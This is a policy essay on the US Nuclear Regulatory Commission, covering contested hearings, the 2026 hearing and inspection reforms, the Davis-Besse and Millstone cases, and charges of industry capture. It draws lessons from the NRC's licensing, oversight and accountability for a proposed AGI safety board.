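- In January 1984 a licensing board refused to let the finished Byron plant in Illinois operate, because it had no confidence in the checks on the contractors' work. After a further hearing, the board approved the plant that October.
- In 2003 a board sided with Utah, which had argued that military jets might crash into a planned store for spent fuel. The company won a second hearing in 2005 and got its licence in 2006, almost nine years after applying, but never built the store.
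- In 2012 a board ruled that a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs could not have a licence because a French company owned the applicant, which federal law forbade. The commissioners agreed.

The Calvert Cliffs ruling stood, but it concerned foreign ownership, not reactor safety. Morgan Lewis reports that in April 2026 the NRC moved to lift the ownership restriction for owners from OECD countries, which include France.

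Intervenors achieve more than a count of rulings would show. If they contend that an application left something out, the company can resolve the contention by adding the missing material, which improves the application even though neither side has won. Intervenors can also settle. New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper fought the renewal of the Indian Point plant's licences for about ten years, until the owner agreed in 2017 to close the plant. The owner also blamed low electricity prices, so the hearing was probably not the only reason.

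The NRC's old schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary phase of a hearing, and the agency says that phase took substantially longer on average. It normally began only after the staff had finished their review, so it could delay a new reactor's licence by its full length. Long hearings matter less for plants that already have licences, because the NRC can often approve an amendment while a hearing continues. Indian Point ran throughout the dispute over its licence renewal.

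Hearings are cheap compared with the rest of licensing. The NRC estimates that under the old rules applicants, challengers and the agency would together spend $59.9 million a year on 15 contested cases, or about $4 million each. Staff fees for reviewing a combined licence have averaged about $28 million. Intervention looks like a minor part of the cost of a typical project, though it can be very costly for some, such as Shoreham.

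### NRC v. Texas and the right to sue

In September 2021 the NRC licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in Andrews County, Texas. Texas had objected in written comments on the environmental review but had not asked to intervene. Fasken Land and Minerals, a local landowner, had asked to intervene, but the NRC rejected its contentions. Texas and Fasken then challenged the licence in a federal appeals court in New Orleans, which cancelled it, ruling that the agency had no power to license private storage away from a reactor.

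The Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three in June 2025, without deciding whether the NRC had that power. Federal law lets only a "party aggrieved" by such a licensing decision challenge it in court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the parties to an NRC licensing case are the applicant and anyone whom the agency has admitted as an intervenor. Texas had sent comments but never tried to intervene, and the comments did not make it a party. Fasken could ask a court to review the NRC's refusal to admit it, which it had already done unsuccessfully, but it could not use that refusal to challenge the licence itself.

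The majority's reading has a practical advantage because objectors must raise their arguments while the NRC can still correct a mistake, and a company that gets a licence knows who might sue over it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, thought both challengers had participated enough to count as parties. He objected that the majority let the agency decide who could take it to court.

That objection has some force. A court can correct a board that wrongly refuses someone a hearing, but it considers only whether the contention met the admission rules. If the court agrees with the board, no court may ever examine whether the licence was lawful. The strict contention rule of 1989 therefore determines who can challenge a licence in court as well as who gets a hearing.

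An AGI safety board would find it harder than the NRC does to decide who could be a party. The NRC can presume that people within 50 miles of a reactor have something at stake. Distance would be no guide for an AI system used over the internet, because a catastrophe it caused could harm people anywhere. Under the NRC's approach, either almost everyone would have standing or almost nobody would. The NRC's March 2026 proposal would abolish licensing boards' option to admit someone without standing who could help them reach a sound decision. The agency could find only two cases since 2004 in which a board had used this option. In one the intervenor had standing anyway, and in the other the commissioners overturned the decision.

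### The 2026 hearing rule

Congress and the president have both told the NRC to speed up its hearings. The agency started in November 2025 by rescinding some procedural rules immediately, without asking for public comment, in the Federal Register's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025). It proposed a much larger change in March 2026 and announced the final rule on 30 October. The rule took effect on 3 December and covers cases opened on or after that date.

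The rule sorts cases into three tracks, and each hearing notice must include a "Standard Hearing Completion Date":

| Track | Typical cases | Days to request a hearing | Completion date, in days after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors without an already approved design | 60 | 262 |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments | 45 | 217 |
| Expedited | Some small increases in a plant's power | 30 | 147 to 162 |

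The board has 135 days to decide admitted contentions in a Standard case and 110 days in a Focused case, and it can extend either deadline only in "extraordinary circumstances". In its announcement, which appears in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the agency promises to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. Those targets fall later than the dates in the table, probably because they allow time for appeals.

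The most important change is that a hearing must now begin as soon as a board admits a contention, rather than after the staff finish their technical review. There are exceptions if the staff can't yet take a position or if a party plans to ask the board to dismiss the contention. In March the NRC said it wanted enough time for two separate hearings within the president's 18-month limit for licensing a new reactor. The first would cover the original objections, and the second any that arose from new information.

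### Does the rule preserve participation?

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, says that it does, and the final text gives him some support. The text doesn't change who has standing or raise the bar for a contention, and independent boards will still preside. After receiving 33 comments, the NRC also dropped its harshest proposals, which would have made challengers submit more of their evidence with their first filing and stopped groups and local governments from appearing without a lawyer. The agency had complained that people without legal training often filed improper papers and failed to state their claims clearly. That may be true, but many local groups could not have taken part if they had needed to pay a lawyer.

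Early hearings can also help intervenors. If residents are right about the rainfall records, the company can change its flood walls more cheaply before it finishes the design. Applicants benefit too, because an objection no longer holds up a plant that the staff have already found safe. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) argues that the old process often produced long litigation with little bearing on safety.

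Several smaller changes make the right to a hearing harder to use. People who want to oppose a licence renewal have 45 days instead of 60 to read the application, find an expert and write a contention. The staff no longer have to assemble a file of documents for the hearing, parties generally don't have to disclose internal text and voice messages, and boards don't have to hold oral hearings by default. A company with a permanent legal department can adapt to these changes more easily than a group of volunteers.

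The early start may also weaken the hearing as a check on the NRC. Intervenors used to have the staff's finished safety review before the evidence was heard, and could look for weaknesses in it. Now a board may decide a case on the application alone, and objections to the finished review would have to come later. Under the March proposal, a contention filed after a set date, about when the first hearing should end, had to pass the NRC's test for reopening a closed record. The agency wanted only "critical issues" to pass. Gayed doesn't list this rule among the provisions that the NRC dropped.

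For a new reactor, the staff might publish their safety review well after day 262. If the higher bar then applied, a serious mistake in that review might not get a hearing because the review came out too late. The Union of Concerned Scientists feared something close to this in 1990, and it is probably the best ground for a lawsuit against the rule.

The industry law firm Pillsbury (2026), which has litigated NRC cases for over 60 years, also had doubts. It supported the aim of faster licensing but warned that the proposal could have "unintended and potentially counterproductive outcomes". One risk is that a court cancels a licence because the hearing was unfair, which would hurt the applicant far more than a few months' wait.

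The NRC estimates that the rule would save a net $67.4 million over five years. In March, before it softened the proposal, its estimate was $51.7 million, so neither figure can be very precise. About half of the savings would go to applicants. For a company with billions of dollars tied up in a reactor, an earlier and more certain decision is worth much more than its share of those savings.

An AGI safety board would be under even more pressure to hold early hearings, because companies replace AI models much faster than reactors. But outsiders can't inspect an unreleased model, so until the board published its own test results, they would have to rely mostly on what the developer had disclosed. The NRC's Palisades notice offers a partial solution by letting potential challengers apply for access to sensitive information to prepare their contentions. An AGI board could give qualified challengers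 similar access to a developer's test results, and let them raise new objections under the ordinary standard for a short period after the board publishes its own results.

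## Inspecting operating plants, and the charge of industry capture

A reactor that took a few years to license may run for 40 years or more, so most of the NRC's safety work comes after licensing. Critics who say the industry has captured the agency mostly point to this stage. They argue that the NRC is lenient with running plants because every repair or shutdown it orders costs the owner money.

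### The Reactor Oversight Process

At least two NRC resident inspectors work full time at each operating power plant. They walk through the plant, watch the operators and follow repairs. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to check engineering, radiation protection, security and emergency planning. Until recently, the routine inspections that every plant gets took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site.

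Since April 2000, the NRC has run these inspections under a system called the Reactor Oversight Process. Companies report performance indicators, such as the number of scrams (sudden shutdowns of the reactor), and inspectors add their own findings. The NRC gives each indicator and finding a colour. Where the staff can calculate the risk from a finding, its colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core:

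| Colour | Safety significance | Increase in yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 to 10 in a million |
| Yellow | Substantial | 10 to 100 in a million |
| Red | High | More than 100 in a million |

Suppose a backup pump is broken for three months, and being without it raises the chance of core damage by 24 in a million per year. Over a quarter of a year, the added chance is 6 in a million, so the finding is White.

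A chart called the Action Matrix then sets the NRC's response. A plant with only Green results gets the routine inspections. A White result normally brings a follow-up inspection, and Yellow and Red results bring larger inspections and meetings with more senior officials. If a plant falls in the last of the chart's five columns, the NRC judges its performance unacceptable and doesn't let it run. Fixing these responses in advance makes it harder for an owner to talk the agency out of them, but the NRC can only rate problems that someone has found.

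The industry also inspects itself. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole industry's reputation. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps its reports and grades confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

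Plant workers may be franker with visitors who won't publish what they hear, but this confidentiality prevents outsiders from judging whether INPO is strict. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO worked partly because companies feared what the NRC would do if INPO failed. If he is right, INPO can't make up for a weak NRC.

### What would prove capture

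Leniency alone doesn't prove capture, because a regulator may also be lenient when it is short of staff, misjudges a risk or honestly thinks a repair isn't worth the money. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that an accuser must say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, toward what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry sought the change and plausibly caused it. They define capture as consistent or repeated, so one bad decision isn't enough.

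### Davis-Besse

Critics most often cite Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's reactor in northern Ohio. The lid of its reactor vessel was carbon steel about six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining. The cooling water inside contained boric acid, which corrodes carbon steel. Control rods entered through 69 metal tubes called nozzles, and a crack in one could let the acid leak onto the lid.

Warning signs had appeared for years. In Ideastream's *Davis-Besse Documentary* (2002), David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists says that by 1998 boric acid lay so thick on the lid that workers couldn't see the metal. An NRC official adds that the plant's staff had used crowbars to break off deposits. GAO (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid that the resident inspector saw during a refuelling shutdown in 2000.

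The NRC became worried about nozzles for a different reason, after another plant found cracks running around its nozzles in early 2001. Such a crack could make a nozzle break off and shoot out of the lid, letting cooling water escape. That August, the NRC asked the 12 plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Hubert Bell, the NRC's Inspector General, reconstructed what followed in a December 2002 report, which the engineer Vinod Arora (2013) reproduced in *Davis-Besse*.

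By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an agreed plan. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling on 30 March 2002. It told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive and might affect the region's winter electricity supply. But inspections had already found cracks at all six plants of the same design. NRC staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year, saying that without an inspection they could not assure adequate protection of the public. The agency's lawyers had no objection, and the draft went to the commissioners on 21 November.

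About six days later, a senior NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the draft and asked what the company could do to avoid it. That afternoon FirstEnergy sent a list of measures, offering to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and keep more of its backup equipment available.

On 28 November, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to consider the offer. Three voted to go ahead with the order. A manager then called a second vote on the narrower question of whether a nozzle was likely to break off before 16 February. Everyone agreed that it wasn't, and the NRC accepted the offer. Staff told the commissioners' aides that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five principles for decisions of this kind. The staff didn't write down their full reasons until a year later.

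The plant shut down on 16 February, and inspectors found cracks in five nozzles. In March, during repairs, workers discovered that acid had eaten a hole in the lid about five inches long, up to five inches wide and six inches deep. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, held back the reactor's high-pressure water. GAO called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

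Bell's 2002 report concluded that a desire to limit FirstEnergy's costs had driven the delay "in large part". It also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although the legal test is only whether the agency has reasonable assurance of safety.

All five commissioners rejected most of this. Their chair, Richard Meserve, called the findings mostly "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He wrote that the August notice had let plants justify a later date, and that the staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern about waiting. He added that the cracks were no worse than the staff had predicted and that nobody at the NRC had known about the hole. He accepted only that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's promises.

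Meserve was right that the staff could not be blamed for ignoring a hole they didn't know about. But inspections exist partly to find problems nobody predicted, so a correct forecast about cracks is a weak defence for postponing an inspection. The unanimous vote came only after the manager had narrowed the question. One of the dissenters, the risk analyst Steven Long, told the commissioners in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003) that various parties had misdescribed his disagreement.

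The NRC was more willing to admit that it had missed the corrosion. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) reports that a senior manager acknowledged an "institutional failure" in the agency's work during the 2000 shutdown. The NRC later trained inspectors to look for corrosion and began to examine more closely whether a plant's managers put safety first.

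The reactor stayed closed until the NRC approved its restart in *EA-03-214* (NRC, 2004), two years after workers found the hole. In 2005 the agency fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the largest fine it had ever proposed. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition. Juries later convicted two former employees. The shutdown cost the company about $600 million, so it was a much stronger deterrent than the fines.

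The Davis-Besse case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The NRC set out in a draft order what the public interest required, then moved away from it, plausibly because of FirstEnergy's lobbying. But this was a single delay of about six weeks, and most of the other high-risk plants met the original deadline. FirstEnergy's deception also complicates the charge, because the company would not have needed to mislead a fully captured regulator. The delay prolonged a danger that already existed, since the hole had been growing for years.

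### Millstone and the flood rule

The Millstone case, in Connecticut, lasted much longer. When a plant refuels, workers move hot fuel from the reactor into a pool of water. The safety analysis for Millstone's oldest reactor assumed that they would normally move about a third of the fuel at a time, after waiting for it to cool. But they often moved all of it, sometimes within days of shutdown. George Galatis, an engineer at the plant, objected in 1992 and took his complaint to the NRC three years later. The agency's Inspector General found that NRC staff had known about the practice for years without stopping it.

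*Time* put Galatis on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month, all three of Millstone's reactors were out of service, and the NRC soon required a vote of the commissioners before any could restart. Two stayed closed for more than two years and the oldest never reopened. The NRC also fined the owner $2.1 million, then a record. The NRC's earlier years of tolerance come closer to capture than Davis-Besse does, because they were a pattern. But there is no evidence that the owner had worked to get that tolerance, and inspectors may simply have grown used to a practice that had caused no accident. The harsh response shows that whatever influence the owner had didn't protect it once the case was public.

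The NRC's response to the Fukushima accident tests its rule-making rather than its inspections. In 2012 the agency ordered US plants to keep portable pumps and generators for disasters worse than their designers had planned for. It also told them to recalculate their flood and earthquake risks using current science. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, about two-thirds of plants could face floods worse than they were designed to handle. Power Magazine reports that the NRC told 33 plants to do detailed earthquake studies.

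NRC staff recommended that plants protect themselves against these newly calculated hazards, and the commission tentatively agreed in 2016. But the final rule, which the commissioners approved in January 2019, left this out. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reported that the commissioners split three to two, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. In separate views that the NRC published, one dissenter said the rule was supposed to make plants protect their emergency equipment against the new hazards.

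The majority kept the requirement for the equipment and told staff to deal with the new hazards plant by plant. That approach has some merit, because flood risks differ greatly between sites. But it meant that staff had to justify any further protection separately for each plant.

The 2019 vote clearly moved away from what the staff had recommended and toward what would cost the industry less. It is weaker evidence that the industry caused the shift, because a party-line vote could also reflect an ordinary disagreement about how much regulation is worth having. Japan's parliamentary inquiry, by contrast, concluded that the industry had captured that country's regulator.

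### The safety record

If the industry had thoroughly captured the NRC, plants would probably have become less safe, or at least stopped improving. They have in fact improved a great deal. Michael King, the NRC's top career manager, gives the figures in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026):

- The yearly number of accident precursors, meaning events or equipment faults that noticeably raised the risk of core damage, has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000.
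- There have been about half as many scrams a year since 2020 as in the first five years of the Reactor Oversight Process, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024.
- Findings more serious than Green have averaged about 70 percent fewer a year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.

The scrams are the best evidence, because a company can't easily hide one and inspectors have little discretion in counting them. The fall in serious findings is weaker evidence against capture, since a captured regulator would also report fewer of them. King attributes part of that fall to changes in how the NRC scored security problems. All of these figures provide little evidence about the rarest and worst accidents.

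Starting in the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of US reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety for profit. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these plants with changes at plants that hadn't been sold. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants generated more electricity.

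A likely reason is that a company selling at market prices loses money whenever its reactor stops, so it has good reason to prevent breakdowns. Bell's 2002 report described the danger that such a company also has more reason to resist a shutdown for inspection. Hausman's result suggests that the first effect was larger on average, but it can't rule out more cases like Davis-Besse. Hausman (2014) also warned that reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable, which could weaken the incentive to maintain them.

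### The 2026 inspection cuts

The NRC has used the improved record to justify much less inspection. Congress had asked it in 2024 to find improvements to its oversight, and President Trump's 2025 order told it to reduce "unnecessary burdens". King's plan would cut the yearly routine inspection at a typical site with two reactors as follows:

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
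| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

That is a cut of 38 percent. In March 2026 the commissioners cut engineering inspections further than staff had proposed (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Staff had wanted to reduce them from an average of 280 hours a year to 175. The commissioners instead ordered a 175-hour inspection every three years, or about 58 hours a year. That change alone would raise the total cut to about 44 percent. But the commissioners also kept an inspection that King had wanted to make optional, which covers how plants find and fix their own problems.

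NRC staff will also stop writing up many small problems unless they had an actual effect, such as putting a safety system out of action, though companies must still correct them. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that a White problem no longer counts in the Action Matrix if the company found it first, and that several White results together no longer trigger a more serious response. The NRC will also stop running the mock attacks that test plants' guards. Companies will run them from 2028 while the agency watches, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

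The case for these cuts is reasonable. Many inspections found little, and rewarding companies for finding their own problems may encourage them to look. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* stresses that both resident inspectors will remain at each plant. But a low number of findings doesn't show that an inspection is useless, because companies may take more care when they expect one. King acknowledges that inspectors may miss hidden problems or notice a plant's decline later. His plan also reduces the hours for checking boric acid corrosion, the problem that the NRC missed at Davis-Besse.

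Bradley Crowell, a Democratic commissioner, voted for the plan but attached several warnings in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* (Crowell). He pointed out that inspection hours peaked at almost 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, so part of the safety improvement happened under heavier inspection than King's comparison with 2000 suggests. He wanted to keep an engineering inspection every year until the NRC had studied the effects of the other cuts. He also noted that inquiries into Three Mile Island blamed the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants at the expense of operating ones. In its decision, the commission told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work.

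Matthew Marzano, the other Democrat, wrote in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) that the cuts mean "greater reliance on licensees" to find and fix faults. At his suggestion, the NRC will review its agreement with INPO after it assesses the changes in 2028. Crowell warned that INPO's work should not replace the agency's own.

The evidence that the cuts reflect capture is mixed. The industry asked for less oversight, and King lists responding to that request among the plan's advantages. Ho Nieh, the chair who pressed for less frequent engineering inspections, had worked in the industry as well as on the NRC's staff. But elected officials had ordered the agency to reduce burdens. If the industry shaped this policy, it may have done so mainly through Congress and the White House, where the NRC's independence offers no protection. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture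 also requires harm to the public, and it is too early to say whether the cuts cause any.

### How both charges could be true

The NRC could be guilty of both over-caution and capture, since the first charge mostly concerns new reactors and the second mostly concerns old ones. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies benefit from rules that keep competitors out. On this account, the NRC helps plant owners both by sparing them expensive repairs and by making new reactors slow and costly to license.

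NRC rules treat existing plants and new designs differently. Under its backfit rule, the agency generally can't impose a new requirement on an existing plant unless the requirement is needed for adequate protection or a substantial gain in safety justifies the cost. Companies with new designs don't get this protection from new requirements. *Simplifying the Regulation of Small Nuclear Reactors*, a blog post by Kahn that draws partly on a chatbot's summary of the rules, argues that the rules benefit existing plants by keeping small reactors out. They may have that effect, but Kahn doesn't show that plant owners sought them for that reason.

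History also counts against the explanation that the NRC was protecting established owners. Rothwell (1992) describes in *Can Nuclear Power Compete* how the NRC required costly changes at existing plants, as well as slowing new ones, after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, even accuse regulators of adding so many safety devices that some created new dangers.

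The established companies and the newcomers are not always rivals. The owners of Vogtle added two new reactors beside two old ones, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which already runs reactors, is building a small one at Clinch River. The industry's trade association represents both groups and wants faster licensing. For much of the past two decades, cheap natural gas was a greater threat to old reactors than new reactors were. Since 2025 the NRC has reviewed newcomers' applications faster and inspected existing plants less, which fits a general push for deregulation better than a plan to keep competitors out.

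A simpler explanation is that the burden of proof changes once a plant is running. An applicant must convince the NRC that a new reactor is safe, so any doubt delays approval. To close a running plant, the NRC must justify taking away something that already supplies electricity, jobs and profits, so the plant keeps running while there is doubt. This would make the agency look over-cautious about new reactors and captured when it deals with old ones, even if the industry had no improper influence. The explanation fits Davis-Besse well, since the staff drafted the order on the basis of doubt but wanted something closer to proof before issuing it.

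An AGI safety board would probably face the same problem, because withdrawing a system that millions of people use would be much harder than delaying its release. The board could keep the burden of proof on the developer by granting approvals that expire unless the system passes new tests, but it would need to justify the expiry date in advance. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff had chosen the 31 December deadline largely for convenience, and when the commissioners' aides asked why the plant would be less safe in the first week of January, the staff had no good answer.

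## How the NRC answers to Congress, auditors and courts

Nobody outside the NRC could reverse its decision to let the Davis-Besse reactor run until February 2002. The NRC's Inspector General and Congress's auditors later investigated the decision and published their findings, but no commissioner lost a job over it. Whether this counts as accountability depends on whether the word means that an agency must explain its decisions or that an elected official can order a different decision and dismiss anyone who refuses.

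Critics who say the NRC answers to nobody have a good case if they mean that voters cannot remove its commissioners. Congress never defined "adequate protection", so these unelected commissioners decide how much danger people near a reactor must accept. In January 2019, three of them dropped a general requirement for plants to protect against newly calculated flood risks.

The same complaint applies to the commissioners' slowness. Stein calculates in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that after Congress told the NRC to modernise in 2019, commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals. The agency's own procedures allow 18 to 60 days, and the commissioners met that standard only 20 percent of the time. The law let a president dismiss commissioners for neglect of duty, but no president tried.

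Defenders of independence reply that an independent agency still has to answer questions about its decisions, but from different people. A president who wants more reactors has little reason to ask why the NRC postponed an inspection. A hostile committee chair, an auditor or a judge may ask, and none of them works for the president.

### From one committee to several

Congress oversaw the AEC much more closely than it has ever overseen the NRC. In 1946 it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with 18 members from both chambers, and gave it exclusive control of nuclear legislation. By law the AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", the same words the 1980 plan used for the NRC chair's duty to the other commissioners. From 1951 the AEC also had to submit certain decisions to the committee before acting, which gave Congress time to block them.

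According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the committee seldom needed to block anything because the AEC usually settled policy with it beforehand. A committee member, Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 of "only a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC.

The committee could therefore instruct the AEC as well as question it, but this did little for safety. Its members were committed to expanding nuclear power and often pushed a cautious AEC to move faster. Few others in Congress knew enough to challenge them, and the committee held secret information that other committees couldn't see. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

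Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy abolished* (2020), its role passed to whichever House and Senate committees had jurisdiction over a subject. Several committees then shared oversight of the NRC, and they disagreed about what was wrong with it. A House subcommittee report, *NRC coziness with industry* (1988), accused the agency of failing to maintain an arm's-length relationship with the companies it regulated. Ten years later, senators demanded to know why its decisions took so long.

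Critics of nuclear power gained a platform that the Joint Committee had denied them. But the NRC now faced contradictory demands from people who mostly knew less about reactors than the Joint Committee had. Congress also lost its power to block agency decisions without passing a law when the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

The Joint Committee model still appeals to people who worry about secret and highly technical work. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested it for overseeing the intelligence agencies, though the Senate didn't adopt the idea. Congress might consider it again for an AGI safety board, which would handle dangerous test results that it couldn't publish. The Joint Committee's history shows the risk of giving one small group all the information, especially if its members share a goal that the board is meant to restrain.

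### What each overseer could compel

Before 2025, the NRC's overseers had these powers:

| Channel | What it could compel | What it could not compel |
|---|---|---|
| New statutes | Any lawful change in the NRC's duties, powers or policies | Sound judgment in applying them |
| Appropriations | The size and broad use of the budget, and regular reports | A particular licensing decision |
| Oversight hearings | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if necessary | A change of policy |
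| Senate confirmation | The exclusion of a nominee | The departure of a commissioner in mid-term |
| Inspector General | Access to the NRC's records and staff | A different decision, or punishment for a bad one |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Access to records for an audit | Acceptance of its recommendations |
| Courts | Cancellation or reconsideration of an unlawful decision | The technical answer that a judge would prefer |

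Congress's most powerful check on the NRC is a new statute. In 1990 the NRC adopted a policy for exempting very small radiation risks from its rules, on the grounds that they were "below regulatory concern". Congress revoked the policy by statute two years later. But the NRC's 2026 proposal to let companies ignore some small radiation doses to the public resembles that policy, so revoking one policy may not prevent a similar one later.

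In 1998, Congress used the budget to put more direct pressure on the NRC. In June, the NRC's *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998) warned that a Senate proposal could eliminate more than 700 of the agency's 2,934 staff and damage its ability to keep plants safe. In late July, NRC chair Shirley Jackson wrote to Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the agency's budget, to answer complaints from both chambers' appropriations committees. The Senate held an oversight hearing on the NRC the next day.

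Congress did not make a cut on that scale, but in April 2000 the NRC began its risk-based Reactor Oversight Process. The agency had already been rethinking its inspections, so the threat probably sped up the change more than it caused it. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead describes a Republican Congress that "took aim" during this period at the stronger enforcement that had followed the accident. Both accounts could be right, since a system that concentrates on the largest risks also spares companies from penalties for smaller ones.

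The NRC's fees do not free it from this pressure. In the 1990s, Congress required the NRC to recover about 100 percent of its budget from the companies it regulated, but the fees only offset what Congress appropriated, and the agency couldn't spend more than Congress allowed. This gives the industry an unusual interest in the budget, because much of the saving from a cut goes to licence holders instead of taxpayers. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) proposes paying for licensing reviews from general taxation. Applicants would save money, but Congress would have to weigh funding for their reviews against other spending.

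Presidents also influence the NRC's budget, because the White House decides how much to request, but Congress can authorise more. A Ford White House (1976) memo describes a bill authorising $274.3 million for the NRC in 1977, $24.9 million more than the president had requested. Most of the increase was for safety research, and the Joint Committee wanted the extra money to follow the NRC's original request to the president's budget office. The bill only authorised the spending, and the appropriations committees still had to provide the money.

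Oversight hearings have less direct force. Witnesses who lie to a committee risk prosecution, but a committee can't order the NRC to change a decision. It can only threaten to persuade the rest of Congress to pass a law or cut the budget. The questions also depend on which members are asking. Before a hearing in April 2026, *NRC members face House oversight hearing* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that Democrats planned to ask whether political pressure was eroding the agency's independence, while Republicans wanted further reforms.

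Auditors are better at finding out what happened. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a campaign group's attack on the NRC, cites a 1993 Inspector General's report in which inspectors said they had been dissuaded from finding violations. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this. But the Inspector General had less job protection than the commissioners, because a president could dismiss him or her after giving Congress notice and reasons.

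GAO works for Congress and mostly investigates what members ask about. After the Fukushima accident, GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) urged the NRC to analyse why its oversight differed between regions. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025) examined whether financial pressure on owners might make plants less safe, a question raised in a House report. It found that the NRC used financial information in licensing but generally not in overseeing plants. The NRC can reject GAO's advice, but it then has to defend that choice to Congress, which controls its budget.

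### Courts and technical judgments

Judges can cancel an NRC decision if the agency broke the law, ignored important evidence or failed to give adequate reasons, but they rarely overrule its engineering judgments. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the federal appeals court in Washington let the AEC license reactors in Florida without requiring protection against a foreign attack. Judge Carl McGowan called the law "virtually unique in the degree to which broad responsibility is reposed" in the agency. He was describing the discretion that Congress had given the AEC. The agency would have had that discretion even if the president could have fired its members at will, so the quotation does not show that it was independent, although Stein cites it as support for that.

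The Supreme Court took a similar view in 1983, when it upheld the NRC's assumptions about the long-term storage of nuclear waste. It held that courts should generally defer most to the agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

A court can still make the NRC do its work again. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the agency's finding that used fuel could be stored safely until the country had a permanent repository, because the NRC had not properly considered what would happen if nobody ever built one. For two years the agency issued no licences that depended on the finding while it studied the question. It then reached the same conclusion, with a better explanation. A court can also order the agency to act when a statute leaves it no choice, as one did over Yucca Mountain in 2013.

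Courts are least useful when the NRC is too lenient. They generally won't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, so people living near Davis-Besse would probably have lost if they had sued over the delayed inspection. Judges therefore review far more of the NRC's work on new licences than of its oversight of operating plants.

### The Baran renomination

The Senate's power over appointments had a clearer effect. Jeff Baran, a Democrat, had served on the commission since 2014. President Biden nominated him for another five-year term before his current one ended on 30 June 2023.

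Nuclear News' *Coalition urges Senate to oppose renomination of NRC commissioner Baran* (2023) reported that five pro-nuclear groups, including the Breakthrough Institute and Generation Atomic, opposed Jeff Baran's renomination. They objected to his votes rather than his conduct, saying he had opposed changes meant to speed up the NRC's reviews and supported "overly burdensome" rules for existing plants. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Case Against Jeff Baran* argued that renominating him conflicted with Democrats' growing support for new reactors. It also noted that he owed his original appointment to the period when Harry Reid, an opponent of Yucca Mountain, led the Senate. Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, called Baran "the NRC's resident liberal obstructionist", a description that The Washington Times (2023) endorsed.

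Baran's supporters saw the same record as proper caution. He was one of the two commissioners who voted against the weakened post-Fukushima rule in 2019, and E&E News reported fears that the NRC might struggle to maintain its safety standards without him.

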